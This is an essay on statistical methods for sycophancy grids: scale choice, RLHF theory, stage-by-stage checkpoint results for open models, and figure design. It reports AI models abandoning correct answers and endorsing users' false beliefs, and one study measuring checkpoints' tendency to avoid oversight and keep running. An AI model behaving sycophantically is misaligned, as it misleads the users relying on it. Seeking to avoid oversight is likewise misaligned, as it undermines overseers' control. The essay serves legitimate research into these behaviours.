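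This mistake also occurs when the p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.005, which most people would call strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. If the two come from identical experiments, the estimates are only 1.53 standard errors apart, and the standard error of that difference is 1.41 in the same units. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies that were too small still reported interactions. It calculates that if a two-cell study needs 100 people to find an effect, showing that some condition reduces the effect by 70% takes 800 people across four cells.

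Few teams can do 84 training runs. An alternative is to repeat one cell several times and use its spread as a rough estimate of the error in the others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained one setting five times, each time drawing different documents from the same pool, and concluded that single runs gave a reasonable estimate in settings of that kind. The paper notes that this check covered one model and an earlier version of the recipe, and varied only the choice of documents. In a size grid, it would make sense to repeat at least one small model and one large one, because run-to-run variation may change with size.

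### Percentage points and log-odds

Even with enough runs to establish that the cells differ, we still have to decide what counts as an equal effect. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. Whether the effect of speeding up depends on the starting speed is therefore determined by whether we measure the effect in km/h or in minutes.

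A rise in agreement rate from 50 to 60% and a rise from 80 to 90% are both 10 points. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), which has no upper or lower limit. On that scale the first rise is 0.41 and the second is 0.81. A grid with these two rises therefore has no interaction in points but has one in log-odds, where the second effect is twice as large as the first.

The interaction can even change sign with the choice of scale, as Data Colada warns about regressions that use log-odds. Suppose training raises a small model's score from 50% to 60% and a large model's from 90% to 95%. The small model gains more in percentage points (10 against 5), but the large model gains more in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41). Whether training affects large models more therefore depends on the scale, and many papers never mention which one they chose.

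Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) discussed memory experiments, in which researchers measure the probability of a correct answer but care about the quality of the stored information. He invented a set of results in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in the other, then interpreted them using four possible curves relating quality to probability. Two of the curves preserved the difference in forgetting speed, a third removed it, and the fourth reversed it.

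Loftus's rule is that only crossover interactions persist under every change of scale that preserves the order of scores. Such a change can't turn a rise into a fall, so if training raises agreement in large models and lowers it in small ones, it does so on every scale. The same is true if size raises agreement in one column and lowers it in the other. When all the effects point the same way, some change of scale can remove the interaction.

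The two effects of training equal the main effect plus and minus half the interaction, so they have opposite signs when half the interaction is larger than the main effect. The same is true of the two effects of size. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) concludes more generally that, of the two main effects and the interaction, the smallest is always ambiguous.

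In SYCON Bench's debates, tuning hurt the smallest Qwen and helped the largest, so if those results are right, no change of measurement scale can remove that interaction. The OpenAI grid is harder to classify. Its tuning effects, +0.11 and −0.02, form a crossover, but the −0.02 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the true effect could easily be a small rise. Wagenmakers and colleagues add a category for interactions on the cusp between removable and nonremovable, and this one seems to belong there.

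In practice this uncertainty hardly matters. If tuning had raised the small model from 0.48 to 0.49, a scale that removed the interaction would have to make that one point equal to the eleven points between 0.49 and 0.60. Nobody would propose such a scale. In log-odds, the interaction is 0.53 with a standard error of about 0.16, which supports the same conclusion as before. Loftus's rule covers every conceivable scale, but a reader of a sycophancy grid usually has only two serious candidates and can try both.

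Percentage points are useful because they measure something people care about. If a company wants to know how many more users out of a hundred will be told that their mistaken belief is correct, the answer is in points, whatever is going on inside the model. Points are also defined at 0% and 100%, where log-odds are infinite. Several SYCON Bench cells are at 100%, so to convert them to log-odds an analyst has to count a fraction of a debate as failed, and the size of that fraction affects the result.

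Log-odds are better suited to questions about what training did to the model, because they don't automatically shrink an effect near the ceiling. But near 0 or 100%, one or two answers can change them a lot. De Marez and colleagues also found that a more confident model shifts further in raw log-odds under the same pressure, so an interaction on this scale can reflect confidence alone.

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, complain that psychological theories often predict an interaction without giving the details, so researchers can run an analysis that reliably answers the wrong question. The claim that RLHF makes large models more sycophantic than small ones is also too vague, and anyone making it should name the scale. They can reasonably state the interaction without qualification if it has the same sign in percentage points and in log-odds, but should report both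 estimates if the signs differ.

### Why preference training can look inert near the ceiling

There is also a theoretical reason to use log-odds for preference training. In the textbook version of RLHF, the developer looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The penalty stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. A larger β makes the penalty weaker and the training stronger. The best solution has a simple form:

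new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose there are only two possible answers, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. Divide the formula for the first by the formula for the second. Z cancels, and taking logarithms gives

new log-odds of agreeing = original log-odds + β × (reward for agreeing − reward for disagreeing)

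So training adds a constant to the log-odds, and the constant doesn't depend on how often the model agreed beforehand. It is a push in the same sense as the push from a user's suggestion, except that it comes from training. This is what a push of 1 does from different starting points:

| Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | +13 |
| 50% | 73% | +23 |
| 75% | 89% | +14 |
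| 90% | 96% | +6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | +0.6 |

A small push in log-odds changes a probability p by roughly the push multiplied by p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. If a small pretrained model starts at 50% and a large one at 90%, training that adds 1 to the log-odds of both raises the first by 23 points and the second by 6. Someone reading the grid in percentage points would conclude that preference training mostly affects small models and has little effect on large ones, even though the reward favoured agreement equally in both.

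A lack of room to rise doesn't explain Anthropic's flat rows. By readers' estimates, the 52-billion-parameter model agreed about 75% of the time before RLHF, and 1,000 steps of training moved that by less than 5 points. A push of 1 in log-odds would have raised it to 89%, while a rise from 75% to 80% takes a push of only 0.29.

Averages over many questions are harder to interpret because the formula applies to each question separately. If a model in a cell at 50% is equally likely to agree or disagree on every question, a push of 1 would take its average to 73%. If the model is instead 99% likely to agree with half the users and 1% likely to agree with the other half, the same push would take its average from 50% to about 51%. A cell in the middle of the scale can therefore be as hard to move as one near the top. Where the probabilities of the answer letters are available, calculating the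 log-odds for each question and then averaging them is better than converting the cell's average.

### When the direction depends on the starting model

Real models have far more than two possible answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia extend the analysis to any number of answers. They prove that optimal training increases agreement exactly when, among the answers the original model would give, agreement has a positive covariance with e^(β × reward), meaning that the two tend to rise together. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards.

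Sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Their formula then implies

new log-odds of agreeing = original log-odds + log(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the corrections. This looks like the two-answer result, but there is an important difference. Both averages are over answers that the original model would write, so the push now depends on the original model as well as on the reward.

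In an invented example, a reward model gives 0 to a bare "yes, you're right", 1 to a plain correction and 2 to agreement backed by a fluent argument, and β is 1. A small model can only agree without an argument, so its push is 0 − 1 = −1. A large model agrees fluently, so its push is 2 − 1 = +1. If both agree half the time before training, the small model's rate of agreement falls to 27% and the large model's rises to 73%. This is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove, and it occurs even though the reward model and the strength of training were identical. It would be right to say that preference training caused the large model's sycophancy, but the same training made the small model less sycophantic.

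The direction can also change with the amount of training. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers all get a decent reward, while corrections usually get a poor one and occasionally an excellent one. Weak training depends mostly on the average reward, so it increases agreement. As training gets stronger, the highest-reward answers matter more, and those are corrections. In an invented example, agreeing always gets a reward of 1, while correcting gets 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. A model that starts at 50% agreement would then agree 51% of the time after weak training (β = 0.1) and 15% after strong training (β = 1). So a row that rises and then falls as training continues isn't necessarily noise.

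This theory gives an idealized account of real grids because it assumes a reward model learned from unlimited comparisons and a training process that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real systems only approximate both. For size comparisons, the most doubtful assumption seems to be that training can set the probabilities for each prompt freely. A small model that can't work out from the biography what the user believes can't learn to side with her, however highly the reward model would score that. This may explain why Anthropic's smallest models stayed near 50% even after RLHF, though the reward may also have been neutral on those questions.

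Their experiments support the mechanism more than any claim about size. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three public reward models then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

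That second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. If it scores agreement higher on a prompt, picking the highest-scoring answer will tend to pick agreement. Shapira and colleagues also obtained the two kinds of answer by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, whereas the theory is about answers the original model would write without such instructions. They note that the reward models may have been responding to the encouraging style of the agreeing answers.

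The only comparison involving reinforcement learning is between a supervised fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and a version of it trained further with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic. Because both models are the same size, the comparison can't show whether the effect of training changes with size.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of refusals, gives better evidence that the starting model matters. The researchers took a partly pretrained model and trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of web text and another on 500 million tokens of safety-related text. Both copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds each. DPO eroded refusals in both, but much less in the copy trained on safety text. The order of the two copies was the same with a different set of human preferences, and a similar gap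 appeared after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

The two copies were the same size, so this is an interaction between preference training and the pretraining text. If the models in a size grid also differ in their pretraining text, an interaction with the text would look exactly like an interaction with size.

A direct test of the theory would start with models of several sizes from one family, all pretrained on the same text. Before any preference training, the researchers would collect each model's own answers, score them with the reward model they planned to train against, and calculate log(m₁/m₀). If the theory is right, that number should predict how far each model's log-odds move and which models become less agreeable.

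## Separating the stages and amounts of training

In a grid with only two columns, one column usually holds pretrained models and the other holds released models. The difference between them combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and often a final round of reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence of what preference training does alone.

SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 show how much this can hide. On the opinion test with made-up biographies, each released model agrees with the user 20 to 22 points more often than its pretrained version does. Someone who had only those two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) would think the three models had much the same history. Yang and colleagues also tested the checkpoints in between, and the points turned out to come from different places:

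| Model | By the end of supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | After preference training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | +20.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +20.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 | +21.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 | +21.4 |

Preference training accounted for none of the rise in SmolLM3, a tenth of it in OLMo 3 and a third of it in Tülu 3. The last stage in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on questions whose answers can be checked. SmolLM3 had no RLVR stage. Its developers instead averaged the weights of the preference-trained model with those of an earlier version trained on long texts.

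### Three tests at every stage

Yang and colleagues ran two more tests on the same checkpoints. In SycEval, a model answers 500 maths and 500 medical questions, and the tester then argues for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented journal article. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. Its prompts include requests for advice, statements that rest on an assumption, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o judged whether each reply comforted the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing. These are the scores in percent:

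| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
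| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the corresponding score after preference training. Across the nine comparisons, preference training raised the score in four by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four by an average of 3.6 points, and left one unchanged. The mean change was a rise of 0.3 points.

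Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these models. This seems right for ELEPHANT, because the scores rose 27 to 35 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning and then changed by at most 4 during preference training.

But the 92% figure overstates the contribution of supervised fine-tuning. It is Tülu 3's opinion-test score after that stage, 84.8, divided by its final score, 92.0. A neutral score on that test is 50, and the pretrained model already scored 72.1. Preference training supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained over the two stages, or 36%, and cut the share of answers that went against the user from 15.2% to 8.0%. In log-odds, supervised fine-tuning moved the average score by 0.77 and preference training by 0.72, so the two stages contributed about equally on that scale.

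The count of four out of nine also depends on which measures are averaged. The ELEPHANT score in the table averages four of the seven measures that Yang and colleagues collected on open-ended replies. Averaging all seven changes the effect of preference training on Tülu 3 from −0.8 to about +1.5 points and raises the count to five out of nine. Most of the difference comes from one of the three omitted measures, how often Tülu 3 avoided giving the forum posters direct guidance, which rose from 67% to 83% during preference training.

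### One stage with opposite effects

In all three families, the score after supervised fine-tuning is higher than the pretrained score on the opinion test and ELEPHANT, and lower on SycEval. A reader who knew only SycEval would say that supervised fine-tuning makes models less sycophantic. Even that holds only for maths:

| Model | Maths, pretrained | Maths, fine-tuned | Medicine, pretrained | Medicine, fine-tuned |
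|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6 | 37.0 | 66.1 | 86.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 76.8 | 46.9 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 61.2 | 79.6 |

The fine-tuned models gave up correct answers to maths questions far less often than the pretrained ones, but two of the three gave up correct medical answers far more often. Perhaps a model that has learned to work through a maths problem can find the error in the user's argument, but has no similar way to check a medical fact.

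The overall SycEval score also depends on the mix of subjects. It covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that gets better at maths has more maths in its score. Calculated from the published rates, the share of maths questions in the score rose from about a third for the pretrained Tülu 3 to 55% after fine-tuning. If both subjects counted equally, the drop in Tülu 3's score would be 4.3 points instead of 8.1.

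For SmolLM3, the apparent effect of supervised fine-tuning also depends on which earlier checkpoint it is compared with. The developers mid-trained this model on reasoning examples between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Its SycEval score fell from 65.9 to 24.5 after mid-training, then rose to 53.4 after supervised fine-tuning. The final score is 12.5 points lower than the pretrained model's but 28.9 points higher than that of the mid-trained model, which is where fine-tuning started. The directions are reversed on the opinion test, where the fine-tuned model scored 20.4 points higher than the pretrained model and 4.3 points lower than the mid-trained one.

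Comparing a stage with the preceding checkpoint is right in principle, but the comparison is unreliable here because the mid-trained model mixes its reasoning into its answers, and Yang and colleagues warn that its ELEPHANT scores aren't directly comparable with the others. A report of a stage's effect should at least name the checkpoints before and after it.

### The filtered answers of the pretrained models

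Pretrained models often replied to ELEPHANT's prompts with loops or nonsense. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini pick out the replies that were fluent and addressed the user's situation. Between 15 and 48% of the pretrained models' replies passed, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. The pretrained models' scores in the table above are based only on these replies and would be 10 to 16 points lower without the filter, presumably because garbled replies rarely comfort the user.

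Some filter was necessary, but the replies that passed it may be to the easier prompts, so the gap of 27 to 35 points between the pretrained and fine-tuned models is uncertain. Scoring each fine-tuned model on only the prompts its pretrained version answered coherently would help. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and preference training is much safer, since over 90% of replies from most of those checkpoints passed the filter.

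A coherence filter can miss answers that are coherent but uninformative. In another part of ELEPHANT, the models gave only a verdict on posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The pretrained SmolLM3 cleared 0.2% of them and the pretrained OLMo 3 cleared 99.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that neither figure measures sycophancy, because each model gave almost the same verdict to every post, and they leave the verdicts out of the average.

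### From training data to cause

To find out why the scores changed, Yang and colleagues measured how far each training example moved a model's activations along a "sycophancy direction". They calculated this direction as the average difference between the model's activations when it gave the agreeing letter on the opinion test and when it gave the other letter.

Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same in two of the three families, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But developers had used 7 to 43 times as many examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family also came from that stage. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy at that stage, but acknowledge that these scores don't establish a cause.

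The scores probably do not measure exposure to sycophancy at all. The highest-scoring dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of maths problems about invented people, and solving them involves no sycophancy. In one, Mr. Johnson takes his three children to the community pool and wants to know what the tickets and snacks will cost. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words, and the biographies they used to find the direction are also full of named people.

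The direction also had little influence on OLMo 3. When Yang and colleagues added it to the activations, a judge's sycophancy ratings of open-ended replies rose by at least 20 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 points (standard error 3.4) in OLMo 3.

Counting examples also ignores the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, which is some evidence against the paper's title, *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Frontier models that had gone through preference training generated a sizable part of the fine-tuning data, so the preferences used to train those models may have reached SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 through supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility and can't rule it out.

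The data analysis doesn't cover the largest late change in the results. OLMo 3's agreement on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points during RLVR, more than during supervised fine-tuning and preference training combined. Developers publish the prompts and rewards for that stage but not the model's answers, which the analysis would need to score. On political questions, OLMo 3's agreement with users rose from 75% to 93%, and nobody has explained why rewarding checkable answers would cause this. It doesn't seem to be a general effect of such rewards, as Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points from the same kind of stage. Tülu 3 had less room to rise, but even in log-odds its gain was about a fifth of OLMo 3's. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the final stage strengthened the effect of misleading cues in related models, so OLMo 3's rise may not be a fluke.

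The results also come only from small models, with one size per family. In SYCON Bench's debates, post-training had opposite effects on the smallest and largest Qwen models, so these stage effects may not hold at 70 billion parameters. An obvious next step would be to test the stages of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in the same way.

### A preference stage that more than doubled giving way

Camila Blank and colleagues studied the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, and for OLMo 3 they blame the preference stage. Their test asks a factual multiple-choice question and then challenges the model's answer. Eleven of the challenges name no alternative, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research has proved the answer incorrect. Six others name a specific wrong option. All 49 models in the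 study had answered the same 1,000 questions correctly beforehand, which removes the problem of unmatched items at the price of using easy questions. These are the percentages of right answers that the models gave up:

| Model | No answer named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| OLMo 3, released | 33.0 | 94.5 |
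| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3, released | 5.3 | 65.7 |

When the challenge named no answer, preference training more than doubled the rate of giving way in OLMo 3 but lowered it in Tülu 3. Yao and colleagues, who found the same fall in Tülu 3, cite this work as showing that giving way "grows mainly at the preference stage", but that is accurate only for OLMo 3.

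The same table explains why Yang and colleagues saw so little change in OLMo 3 at this stage. Every rebuttal in SycEval names a wrong answer. When a challenge in Blank and colleagues' test named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training could hardly have raised that rate. Half of SycEval's rebuttals also come before the question, in a fresh prompt, so its score mixes the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues found to have different origins. Yang and colleagues didn't test a bare challenge, the condition in which OLMo 3's preference training had its clearest effect. Blank and colleagues tested no pretrained models, so they can't tell how much of the remaining 12.5% predates supervised fine-tuning.

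### Same stage, different data

The strongest evidence in Blank and colleagues' paper comes from models they trained themselves. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected answer. The student is meant to learn from the difference in quality, but the two models also differ in how readily they back down when challenged. Under the challenges that name no answer, Qwen3-32B gave up 13.6% of its right answers and Qwen3-0.6B gave up 0.6%.

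Training the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on this half alone raised its rate from 12.5% to 38.1% (the paper's main text gives 35%). Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%. The swap also reduced accuracy on the full question set from 58% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to state a letter in time. Still, across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the more sycophantic the preferred teacher was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the student became (R² = 0.76).

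Tülu 3 gives an even cleaner comparison. Blank and colleagues took its fine-tuned version and its original preference prompts, and had the two Qwen models write new answers. Preference training on these new pairs raised the rate of giving way to a bare challenge from 11.4% to 27.0%, whereas training on the developers' own pairs had lowered it to 7.0%. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the opposite effects came from who wrote the answers. But when the challenge named a wrong answer, the same training on the new pairs lowered the rate from 71.4% to 59.7%.

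It is therefore hard to define "the effect of preference training" without naming the data. In these pairs, the preferred answer was the one from the larger model. Nobody had marked the agreeable answer as better, so the usual explanation based on human approval doesn't fit.

Individual pairs in OLMo 3's preference data look harmless as well. Sonnet 5, used as a judge, rated preferred and rejected answers as agreeing with the user about equally. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues then removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had ranked as most responsible for sycophancy, but sycophancy did not fall. If the signal is spread this thinly across the pairs, scoring examples one at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, could easily miss it.

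These experiments support a causal claim better than a comparison of released checkpoints, because the researchers changed the preference data and kept the starting model fixed. Their main limits are that the student models are small and that they cover only factual multiple-choice questions.

### More of the same training

A stage's effect can also depend on how much of it a model gets. Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on random samples of the pairs written by the two Qwen models. With 10,000 pairs, it gave way to 14.3% of the bare challenges, barely more than the 12.5% it started from. The rate was 17.9% with 20,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, 31.1% with 75,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A team that stopped at 10,000 pairs might well have reported that preference training has no effect.

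The curve isn't always this regular. In the early study *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tracked a model through one run of reinforcement learning on preferences. Some forms of sycophancy increased as training went on, but mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake (such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet), showed no clear trend.

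Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found a curve that goes up and then down. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals all give an agent reasons to keep running, gain resources and avoid oversight. They gave 76 scenarios about such behaviour to 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of OLMo 3 that writes out its reasoning. GPT-4o judged the replies. These are the percentages that it counted as showing the behaviour:

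| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
| RLVR, step 50 | 38.2 | 27.6–50.0 |
| Step 75 | 40.8 | 29.0–51.3 |
| Step 100 | 36.8 | 26.3–48.7 |
| Step 125 | 35.5 | 25.0–46.1 |
| Step 175 | 34.2 | 23.7–44.7 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 |
| Step 275 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
| Step 350 | 36.8 | 26.3–47.4 |
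| Step 450 | 35.5 | 25.0–46.1 |
| Step 600 | 31.6 | 22.4–43.4 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4 | 10.5–27.6 |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1 | 9.2–25.0 |
| Released | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 |

All checkpoints from step 50 onwards come from training with verifiable rewards, so the long decline can't show what more preference training would do.

### Picking two checkpoints

Most studies have only two or three checkpoints, and with this curve the choice would decide the finding. The published counts of scenarios whose verdict changed are enough for an exact test of each comparison:

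| Comparison | Change in points | p | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning to step 200 | +21.1 | 0.004 | Further training nearly doubles the behaviour |
| Supervised fine-tuning to step 800 | −2.6 | 0.83 | Further training makes no difference |
| Supervised fine-tuning to release | −13.2 | 0.02 | Further training halves the behaviour |

Two of these conclusions contradict each other, and both are statistically significant. The p-value for step 200 is somewhat too small because that checkpoint is the highest of many, but a team with only that checkpoint couldn't know this.

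The choice of baseline matters just as much. Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising during preference training and early RLVR. Most of that rise happened before RLVR began, as the rate went from 25.0 to 38.2% during preference training. In the first 175 steps of RLVR the rate stayed near its starting point, and the peak at step 200 is only six scenarios higher, about one standard error. Compared with the model it started from, RLVR first did little and then lowered the rate by 26 points. The evidence that preference training caused the initial rise is only moderate, since the verdict changed for the worse in 18 scenarios and for the better in 8 (p ≈ 0.08).

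The measurement is also weakest at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same replies. At step 200, the two judges agreed on 55% of them. Since GPT-4o counted 46% of the replies as showing the behaviour, a second judge answering at random would have agreed with it on about half. Agreement was higher at release, at 88%, but partly because either judge would flag few replies by then.

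Replies were also limited to 1,024 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), which may have cut off some of the model's reasoning before it reached a decision. If reinforcement learning changed how long the model reasons, part of the curve could come from how much of that reasoning the judge saw.

The fall from supervised fine-tuning to release is better supported. Alparslan and colleagues give slightly different p-values for it in the abstract and the body, but all are below 0.05. They also tested the 32-billion-parameter version at those two points, and its rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Both models dropped by ten scenarios out of 76, so there is no sign of an interaction with size in percentage points. They tested no checkpoints in between for the larger model, so it is unknown whether its rate also rose first.

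### Equal steps and equal training

Even if such checkpoints had existed, comparing the two models at the same step number could have been misleading. How much one step changes a model depends on the learning rate, the number of answers used in the update and the model itself. Tülu 3's final stage, for instance, changed the larger model's weights far less than the smaller one's. Two models at step 800 may therefore have had quite different amounts of training in any sense that matters for behaviour. Each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model that entered the stage, or its gain in reward since then, would be a better guide to how much the stage had changed it.

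## Drawing and reporting the grid

A study that tests several sizes at several stages can easily have dozens of cells, and most readers will see them only as a figure. The figure is usually a heatmap, a table in which colour shows each cell's value. It shows the whole grid at once, including its gaps. If Ganguli and colleagues' 88 cells were drawn as a heatmap with an empty column for models without RLHF, readers would find it hard to credit the 22-billion-parameter threshold to size alone.

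Heatmaps are bad at nearly everything else. Hue conveys quantities poorly, as *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) points out, and viewers seem to respond instead to features that the colouring creates. In a size grid, a sharp edge between two colours could look like a threshold even if the scores rise smoothly. Small differences disappear, and a cell based on 7 answers looks as reliable as one based on 98.

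### Setting up the heatmap

The size axis should have logarithmic spacing, so that equal distances mean equal ratios. Ganguli and colleagues' models run from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. A linear axis would squeeze all the models below 22 billion into the bottom eighth, while a logarithmic axis would spread them over about three fifths.

Models with no preference training should have their own column, separated from the others by a gap. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, and on a linear axis a reader could easily mistake a model with 50 steps of RLHF for a pretrained model. If the columns are training stages, they should be labeled by name, since equal spacing between stages doesn't mean equal amounts of training.

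*Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* recommends a diverging colour scale, with a pale middle and a different colour on each side, when a central value has a meaning of its own. For the opinion tests, that middle should be 50%. Plotting software usually stretches the colours from the lowest score in the data to the highest. The lowest of Yang and colleagues' opinion scores is 71.4%, so the pretrained models would get the colour at the bottom of the scale and look neutral. All the agreement would then seem to come from post-training. For a flip rate, a single colour that deepens from zero is enough.

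Panels that show the same measure should use the same scale. Red and green are a poor choice for marking bad and good. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) lists red–green and rainbow scales among those that distort data or that people with colour-vision deficiency can't read.

Each cell should then show the score and the sample size. *Exploring clinician preferences for visualizing wearable health data* began with colour-only heatmaps, then added numbers after feedback from a clinician. Readers also need the sample size to judge how precise a score is. The pretrained 7B Qwen model's score of 71.43% in SYCON Bench's debates could come from 98 debates or from only 7. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard one for proportions, would be 62 to 79% with 98 debates and 36 to 92% with 7.

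Printed numbers are a safer way to show uncertainty than colour. *Evaluating Encodings for Bivariate Edges in Adjacency Matrices* (2026) tested several ways to show an average and its spread in one cell, including mixing white into the colour to represent the spread. That would be confusing on a diverging scale, where a pale cell already means a score close to neutral.

Untested cells should be visibly blank, with hatching instead of white if white also means neutral. Smoothing the colours across them would show results that nobody measured. Cells that the researchers tested but could not compare, such as those where a pretrained model scored no better than guessing, need a different mark.

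### Lines by size

For most of the grids in this literature, a line plot is better than a heatmap, with size on the horizontal axis and one line for each level of training. Readers can compare heights on a common scale, which *Effective data visualization strategies in untargeted metabolomics* describes as the most effective way to compare magnitudes, and each point can have an error bar. *PlotTwist*, which describes a web app for plotting biological measurements, suggests lines for up to about 20 series and heatmaps for more than 10, up to several hundred. By that standard, even an 88-cell grid could be drawn either way, and a grid with three sizes and two levels of training doesn't need a heatmap.

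If the lines aren't parallel, the grid has an interaction on the plotted scale. In Qwen's debates, the pretrained line goes from 71 to 100 to 89% and the tuned line from 15 to 98 to 100%. The lines cross between 14 and 72 billion parameters. Lines drawn from real data are almost never exactly parallel. As saskoer.ca's *two way anova* explains, the interaction is significant only if a test can distinguish the lines from parallel ones.

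Whether the lines cross can also depend on which factor is on the horizontal axis. In the small grid of OpenAI models, the pretrained scores were 0.48 and 0.49 and the FeedME scores were 0.46 and 0.60. With model size on the horizontal axis and one line per type of training, the lines cross. With training on the horizontal axis and one line per model size, they spread apart without crossing. A report can show both plots, since they take little space.

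Papers often plot a single line instead of the full grid. Between 14B and 72B, Qwen's pretrained score fell by 11 points and its tuned score rose by 2. Averaging the two scores gives 43% at 7B, 99% at 14B and 95% at 72B, which hides these opposite changes and makes it look as if size stopped helping after 14B. Plotting only the largest model would show a rise from 89% to 100% with tuning, as if tuning stopped models from giving way. In Anthropic's 2022 grid, plotting only the largest model would give a nearly flat line at about 75% and hide that smaller models were close to neutral.

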